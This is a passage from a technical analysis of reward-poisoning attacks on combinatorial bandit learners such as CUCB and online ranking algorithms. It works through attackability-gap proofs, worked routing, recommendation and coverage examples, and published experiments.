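For CUCB we can avoid the problem by looking at its estimates directly. The attacker leaves the target's base arms alone, so with high probability CUCB's estimate of the target's reward is at least r_S(μ). Once CUCB has observed each base arm of a rival about 2d²L² log(4mT³/δ)/gap(S)² times, where δ is the allowed probability of error, its bonuses are too small to lift that rival above the target. Counting plays as in the negative case below gives an attack budget of order m d³ L² log T/(p* · gap(S)²) for any triggering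 rule.

### Steering the learner in version 1

In version 1, the attacker reports a cost of 1 every time the learner drives route A, so the learner observes a cost of 1 for A and 0.8 for Q. The learner soon plays Q almost all the time, which makes the bonus on Q's edges negligible. It then returns to A only while A's bonus exceeds the 0.2 difference in cost. After a million rounds, the bonus √(3 ln t/(2N)) equals 0.2 at N ≈ 518.

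The attacker can therefore keep the learner on the slower route in more than 999,000 of the million rounds by changing roughly 520 outcomes. The learner loses 0.3 in each of these rounds, or about 300,000 in total. If each edge cost is either 0 or 1, half of A's costs are already 1, so the attacker needs only about 260 changes.

### Why a negative gap protects the learner

If gap(M) < 0, the attacker has to make the target look better than it is, in addition to making the rivals look bad. A sublinear budget is not enough for this, because a learner that keeps playing the target keeps observing the target's own base arms, and each true observation dilutes the false ones.

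The proof uses CUCB as the resisting learner. Its bonus is √(log(4mt³/δ)/(2N)), which is slightly larger than the standard one. Define the threshold

N₀ = 6dLC/|gap(M)| + 18d²L² log(4mT³/δ)/gap(M)².

The key lemma is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, CUCB plays a super arm S from M only if it has observed some base arm in O_S at most N₀ times. To prove it, suppose CUCB has observed every base arm in O_S more than N₀ times, and let g = |gap(S)|, which is at least |gap(M)|.

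1. *The attacker's influence is small.* A budget of C can move the average of a base arm with more than N₀ observations by at most C/N₀. By the first term of N₀, this is at most g/(6dL).
2. *The noise is small.* By the second term of N₀, the bonus is also at most g/(6dL), and with high probability the untampered average lies within one bonus of the true mean.
3. *The optimistic values are nearly right.* For each base arm in O_S, the optimistic value is therefore at most g/(2dL) above the true mean and at most g/(6dL) below it.
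4. *The target looks poor.* By bounded smoothness, errors of this size raise the apparent value of S by at most g/2, to r_S(μ) + g/2.
5. *A rival looks better.* Let S′ be the rival that attains the maximum in the definition of gap(S). Even if the attacker has driven every base arm outside O_S down to 0, monotonicity and smoothness put the apparent value of S′ at r_{S′}(μ[S]) − g/6 or more. Since the gap is negative, this equals r_S(μ) + 5g/6.

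S′ therefore looks better than S by at least g/3, so an exact oracle does not return S. This contradicts the assumption that CUCB plays S, which proves the lemma.

We still have to turn the lemma into a limit on how often CUCB plays the target. Each time it plays a member of M, some base arm in that member has at most N₀ observations, and we charge the play to that base arm. Each play charged to a base arm has a probability of at least p* of revealing it. A standard concentration bound (Chernoff's) then shows that, with high probability, a base arm with at most N₀ observations has had at most 4N₀/p* chances to appear. With m base arms in total, CUCB plays super arms from M at most

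4mN₀/p*

times. The two high-probability events hold together with probability at least 1 − 3δ/2.

N₀ grows in proportion to C, plus a logarithmic term. If C is a vanishing share of T, so is the number of target plays, which is a much stronger bound than the T/2 in the definition. The test gives the same answer if C instead measures the total size of the changes. The proof still works because its first step only needs the total shift in a base arm's outcomes to be at most C, and the attack for positive gaps still works because no change is larger than 1.

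### What version 2 costs the attacker

In version 2, the attacker can make A appear to cost 1, but Q truly costs 1.2. To make the routes look equal, it must take an average of 0.2 off Q's reported cost each round the learner drives Q. If edge costs are 0 or 1, each changed outcome takes off 1, so the attacker must change one outcome every five rounds. That is about 200,000 changes in a million rounds, and the number grows in proportion to T.

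The general formula gives a weaker guarantee. For T = 10^8, C = 10^4, δ = 0.01, d = 2, L = 1, m = 3 and p* = 1, the first term of N₀ is 600,000 and the second is about 112,000. Multiplying their sum by 12 gives a limit of about 8.5 million target plays, or 8.5% of the rounds.

This bound is quite loose. Every trip along Q reveals both of its edges, so the lemma alone limits the learner to about 712,000 trips, without the factor of 12. The attacker cannot reach even that number, because at one change per five trips, a budget of 10,000 is enough for about 50,000 trips, in addition to some that the learner would have made anyway while exploring.

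The formula is also uninformative for short runs. At T = 10^6 and C = 1,000, it gives a limit of 1.8 million target plays, which is more than the number of rounds. If the budget grows like √T, the limit falls below T/2 only at about six million rounds.

### A learner that fails in version 2

An instance is unattackable if at least one low-regret learner resists the attack, but other low-regret learners may still fail on it. For example, the successive elimination learner of the previous section never returns to an option it has dropped. When this learner faces version 2, the attacker reports a cost of 1 for A and 0 for each edge of Q while both routes remain.

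Suppose the confidence radius for each edge is √(log(2mT/δ)/N), with T = 10^6 and δ = 0.01. The learner then drops A after about 180 trips on each route, and the attacker has to change at most about 550 outcomes. The learner takes Q for the rest of the run, even though true observations soon show that Q's cost is 1.2. Given the same observations, CUCB would go back to A, because it never drops a super arm.

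Every learner with low regret is therefore vulnerable when the gap is positive. A negative gap guarantees only that learners that keep comparing all their options, such as CUCB, can resist, so an operator who replaces CUCB with an elimination algorithm may lose this protection even if the problem stays the same.

### When CUCB cannot be forced off the optimum

So far the attacker has wanted a particular target. An attacker who only wants to cause regret is content with any inferior super arm. Balasubramanian and colleagues do not treat this aim separately, but their lemma covers it if we let M contain every super arm except the best one, S*, which we assume to be unique. The gap of this M is negative if

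for every S ≠ S*, there is some S′ ≠ S with r_{S′}(μ[S]) > r_S(μ).

Under this condition, CUCB plays inferior super arms at most 4mN₀/p* times. If the worst super arm falls short of the best by D, the true regret is at most 4mDN₀/p*, with high probability. For a fixed instance, this bound is of order C + log T. In version 2, Q is the only inferior route and its gap is negative, so the condition holds. With T = 10^8 and C = 10^4, the general formula, which is loose, bounds the regret by about 6 million, or 0.06 per round.

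The previous section showed that no learner can have regret of order C + log T against action-aware attackers on all ordinary bandits. That result is consistent with the bound here, which applies only to instances that satisfy the condition. An ordinary bandit never does, because when every other arm returns 0, an inferior arm has a positive gap if its mean is positive and a gap of 0 if its mean is 0.

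If even one inferior super arm has a positive gap, the condition fails and the attacker can steer the learner to that super arm. Suppose the road network in version 2, which is robust, gains a third route, B, with a single edge of mean cost 0.9. B is worth 1.1, and A is still worth 1 at its worst, so B's gap is +0.1. The attacker still cannot steer the learner to Q, but it can steer it to B by changing about 2,100 outcomes in a million rounds, and the learner then loses 0.4 per round.

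### Why the thresholds depend on p*

Balasubramanian and colleagues use an example with three base arms to show that the definitions of attackability need the factor 1/p*, even though Wang and Chen removed it from the regret bound of CUCB. Their argument fails with the means printed in the paper, but it works if we swap two of them.

The example has base arms a, b and c and two super arms, U and V. Playing U always reveals b and reveals a with probability p < 1/2, so U is worth μ_b + pμ_a. Playing V reveals a and c and is worth μ_a + μ_c. The target is U. In the paper, a and b have mean 1/2 and c has mean 1/4, so U is worth 1/2 + p/2, and V is worth 1/2 once c's observed reward is 0. The gap of p/2 is positive, so the instance is attackable by the theorem, yet the accompanying text describes CUCB as eventually no longer playing U.

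If b has mean 1/4 and c has mean 1/2 instead, the gap is p/2 − 1/4, which is negative for every p below 1/2, as the text requires. The attacker can still succeed for a long time by reporting 0 for both a and c whenever the learner plays V. In a run of a million rounds, about 1,300 such plays push V's apparent value below 1/4, and CUCB switches to U. If p is one in a billion, playing U will almost certainly not reveal a again before the run ends, so the learner cannot discover its mistake.

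Over a much longer run, U reveals a in a fraction p of the rounds. To keep the learner on U, the attacker has to hold a's average below about 1/4 although its true mean is 1/2, which takes about pT/4 changed outcomes. This number is negligible while T is below 1/p, but it grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds any budget of T^(1−γ′). If the thresholds could depend only on m and d, such instances would be neither attackable nor unattackable. Allowing them to depend on 1/p* means the definition applies only once T is large enough for the learner to have had a fair chance to observe a.

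### Ties at gap zero

The theorem does not cover gap(M) = 0. Balasubramanian and colleagues omit this case because the outcome depends on how the learner breaks ties between super arms that look equally good. This is true of their attack, which does not corrupt the target's own base arms, but an attacker that promotes the target can sometimes break the tie itself.

Suppose each edge of Q has a mean cost of 0.5, so Q's mean cost is 1, the same as A's highest possible cost. The attacker can report a cost of 1 for A and lower Q's reported cost by a small amount γ, as it would to promote a worthless arm in an ordinary bandit. This requires changing about γT outcomes on Q, plus one each time the learner tries A, which happens about 3 ln T/(2γ²) times. Over a million rounds, the total is smallest at γ ≈ 0.035, where it is about 52,000. The table compares the three cases when edge costs are 0 or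 1.

| Mean cost of each edge of Q | Gap | Changed outcomes in a million rounds | Growth with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.2 | at most about 520 | log T |
| 0.5 | 0 | at most about 52,000 | T^(2/3) (log T)^(1/3) |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | at least about 200,000 | T |

Promoting the target's items does not help if a rival set contains all of them. Suppose rewards add up and the learner may choose either the target {1, 2} or its rival {1, 2, 3}. If the attacker reports 0 for item 3, the two sets look equally good, and raising the rewards of items 1 and 2 helps both by the same amount. The learner's choice then depends on its tie-breaking rule.

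### Rivals inside the target set

The gap compares S with every other super arm, including other members of M, even though the attacker would be equally satisfied if the learner played one of those. Including them causes no problem when the gap is negative. Let S be the member of M with the highest true reward. Because its gap is negative, some other super arm has a higher reward than S even after the attacker lowers the rewards of the base arms outside S. By monotonicity, that super arm's true reward is at least as high as its lowered reward, so it also exceeds the true reward of S, and the super arm must lie outside M.

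However, when two members of M tie, the formula can give zero for a target that is easy to reach. If the expected reward of a ranked list depends only on which products it contains, every reordering of the target list ties with it. If M contains all orders of the same products, the formula gives each a gap of at most 0. Comparing S only with lists outside M fixes this. The attack then works as before and does not affect the reorderings, because they contain the same products.

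The remedy does not work for every target set. Two members of M may contain different base arms, and the attacker would then use some of its budget each time the learner played the member the attacker had not chosen. If the learner alternated between them, the required budget could grow in proportion to T.

### Small gaps and approximate oracles

The definitions allow T* to depend on m, d and 1/p*, but in both directions of the proof it also depends on 1/|gap|, which matters when the gap is tiny. If each edge of Q costs 0.5000005, the gap is −0.000001 and the instance counts as unattackable. Over a million rounds, however, the attacker needs to change only about one more outcome than it would for an exact tie. The learner's advantage becomes visible only over far longer runs. In a family of instances whose gap shrinks exponentially with m, the number of rounds needed to see that advantage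 grows exponentially. The proof therefore establishes a classification with thresholds polynomial in m, d, 1/p* and 1/|gap|.

The theorem also assumes an exact oracle. The benchmark for (α, β)-oracles is more lenient. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that a learner could act at random in a fixed share ε of the rounds and still meet the guarantee for an (α, β − ε)-oracle. No attacker could then make it play the target in a share of rounds that approaches one. They conclude that approximate oracles have to be studied one problem and one algorithm at a time.

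### Is the attack as cheap as possible?

Balasubramanian and colleagues do not claim that their attack uses the smallest possible budget, and they leave open both finding attacks with smaller budgets and proving a lower bound. The two-route example shows that a smaller budget can suffice when the gap is small and positive. If Q costs 0.99 in total, the gap is +0.01, and keeping the learner on Q by spoiling A alone takes up to about 207,000 changed outcomes in a million rounds. An attacker who also lowers Q's reported cost by 0.025 needs about 42,000.

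The advantage disappears over longer runs because the budget needed for promotion grows in proportion to T, while the budget needed to spoil A grows like log T. The best mix therefore depends on both the horizon and the gap, so an attacker who does not know how long the learner will run cannot choose it in advance.

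## How does the reward structure make a learner vulnerable?

The attackability gap is the target's reward minus the highest reward any other choice can still earn after the attacker has spoiled every base arm outside the target. Spoiling those arms doesn't change the target's own reward, so the gap is non-negative exactly when the target is the best choice in the spoiled instance. In many common problems this holds for every target, however poor. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* proves this for spanning trees, ranked lists and a coverage problem, and notes that for routes the gap can be positive or negative. The formulas for the size of the gap, the small examples, and the results for display slots and influence campaigns are new derivations from the definition, not published results.

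### Rewards that add up from zero

Suppose the reward of a super arm is the sum of its base arms' outcomes, and the worst outcome is 0. Once the attacker reports 0 for everything outside the target S, a rival S′ keeps only the items it shares with S. It falls short of S by the total mean of the items it lacks, so

gap(S) = min over S′ ≠ S of Σ_{i in S but not in S′} μ_i ≥ 0.

For example, a shop displays three of five products, which sell with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The best display sells 1.5 products per round on average, and the attacker wants the learner to choose the worst, which sells 0.7. If the attacker reports no sales for the two best-selling products, the best competing display appears to sell only 0.6, from the products with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2. The gap is therefore 0.1, the mean of the weakest product in the target display. CUCB then displays a product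 with hidden sales only while that product's exploration bonus exceeds about 0.1. Over a million rounds, the attacker has to erase at most about 2,300 sales.

The gap is 0 only if some rival contains every target item that has a positive mean. This can happen when the permitted sets differ in size, as with the target {1, 2} and the rival {1, 2, 3} in the previous section. A larger rival cannot make the gap negative, because it gains nothing from items the attacker has reduced to 0.

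### Trees can always be attacked, but some routes cannot

Size matters when the learner minimises a sum of costs between 0 and 1. In a sum of rewards, a missing item counts as 0, which is the worst value. In a sum of costs, a missing edge also counts as 0, but that is now the best value. A rival with fewer edges than the target therefore has an advantage that no tampering can remove. If c_e is the mean cost of edge e and |S| is the number of edges in S, then

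gap(S) = min over S′ ≠ S of [ Σ_{e in S but not in S′} (1 − c_e) − (|S| − |S′|) ].

The sum adds up how far the cost of each of the target's unshared edges falls below the maximum, and the last bracket counts how many fewer edges the rival uses. In the two-route example, Q's total is 1.2 in version 1 and 0.8 in version 2, and A uses one fewer edge, which gives the gaps of +0.2 and −0.2 found earlier.

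A spanning tree connects all n nodes of a network without forming a loop, so it always has n − 1 edges. The last bracket is therefore 0 and the gap is never negative. The gap equals 1 minus the highest mean cost among the target's edges that another edge could replace without disconnecting the network. Suppose three towns form a triangle whose links cost 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The cheapest tree costs 0.7, and the most expensive, which is the attacker's target, costs 1.4. If the attacker reports a cost of 1 for the cheapest link, the best rival tree appears to cost 1.5, so the gap is 0.1. Changing about 2,100 outcomes is enough to keep CUCB on the target tree for nearly all of a million rounds.

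The argument requires only that all options have the same number of edges, so it also covers one-to-one assignments of workers to jobs, and street grids in which every permitted route crosses the same number of blocks. In general road networks, it covers any target route with no more edges than any alternative. Such a route has a positive gap if each of its edges has a mean cost below 1, even if the route is very slow.

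A route has a negative gap when the total cost of its unshared edges exceeds the number of unshared edges on a rival route. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example from a social network, in which the target and the best path follow the same edges to a node b and then split. From b, the best path reaches the destination in two edges, while the target takes three edges with a total mean cost above 2. Even if the attacker reports the maximum cost of 1 for both of the best path's remaining edges, the target still looks worse.

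### Ranked lists and coverage

In the cascade model, the user reads down a list and clicks on the first attractive product. The chance of a click is

r_S(μ) = 1 − Π_{i in S} (1 − μ_i),

which does not depend on the order. If the attacker makes all products outside the target list look unattractive, a rival keeps only the products it shares with the target, so its chance of a click cannot be higher. The gap is therefore never negative, provided that reorderings of the target count as the target. If the shop can replace any one product, the gap equals the smallest mean in the list times the chance that none of the other products attracts the user.

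This number can be very small. If ten products each attract half the users, dropping one lowers the chance of a click by only 1/1,024. With a hundred products in total, p* is at most 1/512, and the previous section's general formula for CUCB gives an attack budget of at least about 10^15 over a million rounds. The attacker actually needs far less, because the learner finds the best list by sorting products and does not need to measure the tiny difference between lists. The learner can choose a product reported as worthless only while its bonus exceeds 0.5, and the bonus falls to that level after about 83 observations. For all 90 products outside the target, the attacker therefore changes at most about 7,500 outcomes.

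The coverage problem uses a network with two sides, such as websites and users. The learner chooses a fixed number of websites for an advertisement. Each link between a website and a user has an unknown probability of activating the user, and the reward is the expected number of users activated by at least one website. This reward has two useful properties as a function of the chosen set:

- *Monotonicity:* adding a website never lowers the reward.
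- *Submodularity:* adding a website to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one.

Submodularity means diminishing returns. If each website independently reaches a user with probability 0.5, the first adds 0.5 to the chance of reaching that user, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125.

The attacker reports 0 on every link that starts at a website outside the target, so a rival is worth only as much as the websites it shares with the target. This is at most the value of the whole target because the reward is monotone, so the gap between the target's value and the rival's is never negative. The gap is zero if one of the target's websites adds nothing to the others. Submodularity doesn't affect the sign of the gap, but it matters for the approximate oracle that real learners use on this problem.

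### Rivals that keep something of value

A rival can remain better than the target under attack if the learner knows part of the rival's value without feedback. Suppose a publisher can fill a space with an advertisement that sells with probability 0.5, or lease it at a fixed price of 0.6. Tampering with feedback cannot lower the fixed price, so the advertisement's gap is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. A short route is similarly protected, because using fewer edges saves a guaranteed amount.

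A rival can also earn more than the target with the same items. In the position-based model, users look at each slot of a page with a fixed probability, and the reward is the total number of clicks. Suppose everyone looks at the first slot, half the users look at the second, and the log records which slots they looked at. Two products attract users with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. The attacker wants the weaker one first, which gives 0.8 clicks per round, while the opposite order gives 1.0. Both orders contain the same products, so the gap is −0.2. To hide the difference, the attacker would have to erase half the clicks on the stronger product, or about 200,000 in a million rounds.

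So the attacker's goal matters as much as the reward. If the attacker only wants a product somewhere on the page, the target set contains every page that includes the product, in any order. At least one of these pages has its products in the best order, so the gap is never negative. If the attacker wants the product in the first of K slots, the gap can avoid being negative only if at least K − 1 other products are less attractive. Otherwise, every page with that product on top has a better ordering.

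Influence campaigns are the clearest case of a rival that earns more than the target by using the target's own items. Suppose the target is a person with a single link, which persuades a well-connected friend with probability 0.1. The friend has ten followers and persuades each with probability 0.5. Seeding the target reaches 1.6 people on average, compared with 6 for seeding the friend. Because seeding the target can trigger all the friend's links, the standard attack does not change them, and the gap is 1.6 − 6 = −4.4.

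In a network where everyone can eventually influence everyone else, any set of seeds can trigger every link. The standard attack then has no links to corrupt, and every inferior set has a negative gap. By the theorem, CUCB with an exact oracle would resist being steered to any of these sets. However, the smallest trigger probability can be tiny, so this protection may take effect only after an enormous number of rounds. Large campaigns also have no efficient exact oracle. These complications don't arise in the coverage problem, because influence stops after one step and each link belongs to a single website.

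### Why an approximate oracle needs its own proof

No general test exists for approximate oracles. One reason, given in the previous section, is that a learner can meet the weaker guarantee while choosing at random in a fixed share of rounds. A deterministic oracle can cause the same problem. Suppose the target consists of five websites that reach separate groups of equal size, and the attacker has made all other websites look worthless. An oracle that always replaces one target website with a worthless one still achieves 80% of the best value, which satisfies a 63% guarantee, but the learner never plays the target.

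A negative gap does not ensure resistance either. In version 2 of the two-route example, route A is worth 1.5 and Q is worth 0.8. An oracle that guarantees only half the optimal value may return Q in every round, even if nobody tampers with the feedback.

For coverage, however, Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that an attacker can steer CUCB with a greedy oracle to any target with a positive gap. The greedy oracle picks websites one at a time, each time taking the one that adds most to those already chosen. Under attack, only the target's websites still have value, so the oracle favors them once the learner has enough data.

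In the proof, let m be the number of links, and suppose the bonus on every link from the chosen websites is at most gap/(4m). Suppose also that greedy is about to pick its first website outside the target. Call that website u′, let A be the set chosen so far, and let u be a target website not yet in A.

1. *The gain from u is large.* Replacing u in the full target with a worthless website loses at least the gap. By submodularity, u adds at least this much to the smaller set A.
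2. *Optimism hides at most half of it.* The bonuses inflate the apparent value of A by at most gap/2, so u still appears to add at least gap/2.
3. *The gain from u′ is small.* The attacker has reported 0 on all its links, so its apparent value comes only from bonuses and is at most gap/4.

Greedy would therefore pick u, which is a contradiction. Whenever the learner misses the target, it must have chosen a website with a poorly observed link, one with at most 8m² log(4mT³/δ)/gap² observations. Choosing that website reveals the link once more. With m links and at most m changes per round, the attack needs at most

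8m⁴ log(4mT³/δ)/gap²

changed outcomes. The bound is polynomial, as the definition of attackability requires, but it is very loose. For a network with 7,052 links, a gap of one user and a million rounds, it exceeds 10^18.

### Experiments on social-network and film data

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their attack on part of the Flickr photo-sharing network, with 1,892 nodes and 7,052 directed edges, and on 5,000 films from the MovieLens ratings. For rankings, they converted the ratings into the probability that a random user would give a film at least three stars, and attacked three versions of a UCB learner for the cascade model. They ran each experiment at least ten times. For routes, they drew 100 targets of each kind and ran ten repetitions per target.

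| Problem | Targets | Changed outcomes | Target plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | the next-best group of nodes by average link weight; random nodes with average weight above 0.5 | sublinear | linear after about 5,000 rounds |
| Spanning trees | the second-best tree; the best tree under random weights | sublinear | linear |
| Routes, random targets | the best route under random weights | sublinear | linear |
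| Routes, unattackable targets | long random walks | linear | almost constant |
| Ranked lists | films with a click probability above 0.1 | sublinear | linear |

Comparing the two kinds of route is most informative because only the targets differ, while the network and attack stay the same. The experimenters constructed an unattackable target by extending a random walk until its cost exceeded the length of the shortest path by 0.5. If length here means the number of edges, the gap is at most −0.5. For these targets, the attacker's cost grows linearly because the learner stays on other routes and the attacker keeps corrupting their feedback. The experiment tests only this attack, so the claim that all other low-budget attacks fail still depends on the theorem.

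Random route targets may have done well because a route that is best under random weights tends to have few edges. The published curve averages over 100 such targets, so it does not show whether the attack failed on some of them.

The results are plotted but not tabulated. The plots show that the corruption an attack uses levels off for one kind of route and keeps rising at the same rate for the other. Readers cannot tell from them whether a curve grows like log T or like a power of T, or exactly what budget gives a particular success rate. The coverage plot shows that the attack starts to work after thousands of rounds, although the bound above would allow it to take far longer than any real run.

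The attack on influence campaigns failed. The experimenters left the feedback unchanged for links within a distance of 1, 2 or 3 of the target's seeds and reported 0 for all other links. They ran each setting at least five times, with a learner that used an approximate oracle. In 5,000 rounds, the learner never chose the full target. For most of that time it chose none or a fifth of the target's seeds, with no upward trend. In a coverage experiment of the same length, the learner didn't choose the full target either, but the share of target nodes it chose rose steadily.

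Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that influence campaigns may be harder to attack, or that 5,000 rounds were too few. Another weakness they note in their method is that influence can spread beyond the protected area even when the learner plays the target, so the attacker must keep corrupting the feedback. The negative gaps derived above may also help explain the result, because a rival may be able to use the protected links more effectively than the target does. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations or prove that influence campaigns are safe.

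### Attacks designed for click data

The cascade result assumes that the attacker can change an outcome without changing which products the learner counts as seen. Real click logs don't allow this. Suppose a ranked list starts with a rival product that attracts 80% of the users who see it, followed by a target product that attracts 50%. If the attacker erases the clicks on the rival, the learner counts the users who clicked it as having seen the target product and ignored it. The target product then appears to attract only 10% of users.

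*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) warns of this problem, although its printed example works only if the two products swap roles. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) solves it by moving the erased click to the first target product further down the list. In the example, the target product then appears to attract 90% of users. Moving the click changes two outcomes but keeps the log consistent with the cascade model.

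Clicks create a second difficulty because they are either 0 or 1. The attack by Jun and colleagues on ordinary bandits might require lowering a reward by 0.3, or by more than 1 when the target's estimated mean has just dropped, and neither is possible with clicks. Zuo and colleagues let the attacker compare each rival with an older, lower-confidence estimate of the target, the last one for which a permitted change was enough. They prove that the required change is then always possible.

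Their attack on a UCB learner for the position-based model chooses K − 1 other products at random to accompany the target product and leaves their clicks unchanged. It keeps the target on the page in all but about log T rounds and changes on the order of log T clicks. Both bounds contain the factor 1/κ², where κ is the chance that a user looks at the last slot. If one user in five looks there, the factor is 25. For the cascade model, the bound on lost rounds contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the list. The bound on changed clicks has no such factor, because the attacker changes clicks only on products that users reached.

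Zuo and colleagues also give an attack that does not require knowing the learner's algorithm. It erases clicks on outside products with just enough probability to make them look worse than the target, as in the two-armed example where the attacker hid 5/9 of the successes. The attack works against any ranking learner that shows inferior products in at most about log T rounds, but the bound on the corruption it needs is higher than for the specialised attacks.

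The reported experiments cover only the position-based attack and run for 100,000 rounds. With 16 artificial products and eight slots, it changed 50% fewer clicks than a simpler attack that erased every click outside the target and its companions. With 100 MovieLens films and ten slots, it changed 40% fewer. Both attacks placed the target on the page about equally often. Erasing the companions' clicks as well did not work, even though the number of changed clicks grew linearly with the number of rounds. Some companions are always on display, so that approach has to keep erasing clicks throughout the run.

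Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the target product ranked first. Their first attack changes the list the user sees, as malware in a browser could, but not the clicks. The attacker adds unattractive products to the catalogue, some of them as companions for the target. Whenever the learner lists a product other than the target or its companions, the attacker shows the user an even less attractive one instead, and the learner credits the resulting clicks to the product it chose. The clicks are genuine, so they always fit the user's behaviour. The companions ensure that the target is the best product on its page, which is the condition derived above for a non-negative gap.

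This attack works against any learner that shows the single best ordering in almost every round. In the cascade model, all orderings of the best products are equally good, so a no-regret learner doesn't have to settle on one. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore prove separately that the attack works against a standard UCB learner for that model.

A second attack alters clicks for only a short time. It targets BatchRank and TopRank, two ranking learners that handle many click models. BatchRank splits products into better and worse groups and never merges them again. TopRank records which product has beaten which and never deletes a record. The attacker reports a click on the target product whenever it is displayed and no clicks on anything else, then stops once the learner has placed the target above all others.

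With 50 products, five slots and a million rounds, the published formulas give an attack period of about 11,000 rounds for BatchRank and 4,100 for TopRank, with at most five changes per round. The target can be the least attractive product, which would have a negative gap for the top slot. Like the elimination learner in version 2 of the route example, the learner fails because it cannot revisit a decision made on false data.

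In simulations with 50 products and five slots, averaged over ten runs, both attacks succeeded with total corruption that grew sublinearly in the number of rounds. The short attack put the target on top in almost every round. The list attack took longer against these learners because they had to use genuine clicks to distinguish the target from its companions. At first the target was on top in about one round in five, as in a random ordering of five products. In the position-based model, TopRank settled on the target after about 500 rounds, while BatchRank needed about 60,000.

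All these attackers observe what the learner displays before they act. *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (2025) presents what it describes as the first attack on ranking learners that works across different click models without such observations.

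## Does the attacker need to know the instance?

Computing the attackability gap requires the true means of the target's base arms, and the theorem behind it assumes the attacker knows them. Real attackers usually don't know them at the start and see only the outcomes that the learner's choices reveal. Not knowing the means does not change whether an attack on a single chosen target can succeed, but it can matter a great deal when the attacker would accept any of many targets and an attack can succeed on only one of them.

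### A single target

The standard attack does not use the means, so an attacker can run it on a target with a positive gap without being able to compute the gap. If the gap is negative, knowing the means would not help against plain CUCB. In an ordinary bandit, an attacker with several acceptable arms can pick any one with a positive mean.

The answer is less obvious for linear bandits, because all arms share one hidden parameter vector θ, so a false report about one arm shifts the learner's estimates of the others. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, show that the attacker needs a false vector, within the permitted length, that gives the target arm its true reward and every other arm a lower one. Suppose three arms have features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), θ is (1, 1), and the target is the first arm. The true rewards are 1, 3 and 1. To keep the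 target's reward at 1, the false vector must have the form (α, 1), which gives the other two arms rewards of 2 + α and 2 − α. At least one of these is 2 or more for any α, so the attack fails. Without the third arm, the attack succeeds with α = −2, which lowers the second arm's apparent reward to 0.

The test's only unknown is the target's reward, which the attacker can estimate while the learner plays the target. The attack by Wang and colleagues first makes this estimate and runs the test on it. It then lowers the other arms' rewards to match a suitable false vector. On attackable instances, the attack needs only sublinear total corruption against LinUCB, the linear counterpart of UCB, and against a learner designed to tolerate corruption.

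### One good target among many

An attacker who would accept any member of a target set still has to find one with a positive gap. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a family of instances in which this search takes exponentially long. We can picture each instance as a publisher filling a page from n products b_1, …, b_n and n accessories a_1, …, a_n. Every product sells with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. One accessory, a_i, always sells, and the others sell with probability 1 − 2ε. The attacker does not know i.

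| Option | What the learner observes | Expected reward | With n = 20, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle S_j, for j = 1, …, n | a_j and b_j | sum of the two means | 1.9 for S_i, 1.7 for the others |
| Catalogue | every b_j | sum of all product means, plus a fixed 1 − ε | 18.9 |
| Lease | nothing | a fixed 2 − 2ε | 1.8 |

The attacker wants the publisher to show any one of the bundles. Suppose it picks S_i and reports 0 for everything else. The catalogue then keeps only b_i and its fixed part, so it is worth 2 − 2ε, the same as the lease. S_i is worth 2 − ε, so its gap is +ε. Any other bundle is worth 2 − 3ε and has a gap of −ε. The target set therefore has a gap of +ε, and an attacker who knows i can succeed.

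For n = 20 and ε = 0.1, the learner first shows the catalogue until the optimistic values of the 19 hidden products add up to at most 0.1. With CUCB's standard bonus, this takes 54,150 · ln t rounds, which is about 1.25 million in a run of ten billion rounds. The attacker changes at most about 24 million outcomes, and the learner shows S_i in more than 99.9% of the rounds.

### Why each new bundle takes longer to reach

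An attacker who does not know i has to observe accessory sales, and the learner observes accessory a_j only when it shows bundle S_j. CUCB shows S_j only if two conditions hold, and both depend on the fact that no optimistic value exceeds 1.

- *S_j must look at least as good as the lease.* The optimistic value of b_j must therefore be at least 1 − 2ε.
- *S_j must look at least as good as the catalogue.* Both contain b_j, so the optimistic values of all the other products must add up to at most ε.

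To get one bundle shown, the attacker must therefore make every other product look almost worthless. To try a second bundle S_k, it must raise the apparent value of b_k from at most ε to at least 1 − 2ε. The learner has not yet shown S_k, so new observations of b_k can come only from the catalogue, and they must outweigh all the earlier false ones.

The first lemma puts a number on this. Suppose b_k had x observations when its optimistic value was at most ε, so its average was also at most ε. When the optimistic value later reaches 1 − 2ε, the bonus is still at most ε, and the average must be at least 1 − 3ε. Even if all x′ new observations equal 1, this requires

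(εx + x′)/(x + x′) ≥ 1 − 3ε, or x′ ≥ x · (1 − 4ε)/(3ε).

The published lemma gives x′ ≥ x/(2ε) because its last step drops a factor of 3. At ε = 0.1, the published bound is at least five new observations for each old one. The correct bound is at least two, so the total number of observations at least triples.

The proof also assumes that the bonus never rises, although CUCB's bonus rises slowly with ln t while a base arm goes unobserved. With 20 products, this rise cannot help the attacker. When the learner shows its first bundle, the bonus on each hidden product is at most ε/19, so ln t would have to grow at least 361-fold to lift it above ε.

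The second lemma applies the first repeatedly. Every product outside the bundles shown so far has one observation for each round in which the learner showed the catalogue. Each further bundle multiplies the number of those rounds by the same factor, so the total grows exponentially in the number of bundles tried. The published proof starts the count at a single observation, which is very cautious because the second condition already requires about 730,000 catalogue rounds for the first bundle when n = 20. The table shows the smallest number of rounds under each way of counting, for ε = 0.1.

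| Different bundles shown | Published factor of 5, from one observation | Corrected factor of 3, from one observation | Corrected factor of 3, from the first bundle's true requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 730,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 2 million | 20,000 | 14 billion |
| 20 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 billion | 8 × 10^14 |

The theorem still holds despite the slip, because the corrected factor for the total is (1 − ε)/(3ε), which exceeds 1 whenever ε < 1/4, and the proof already assumes that range.

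### What the attacker loses

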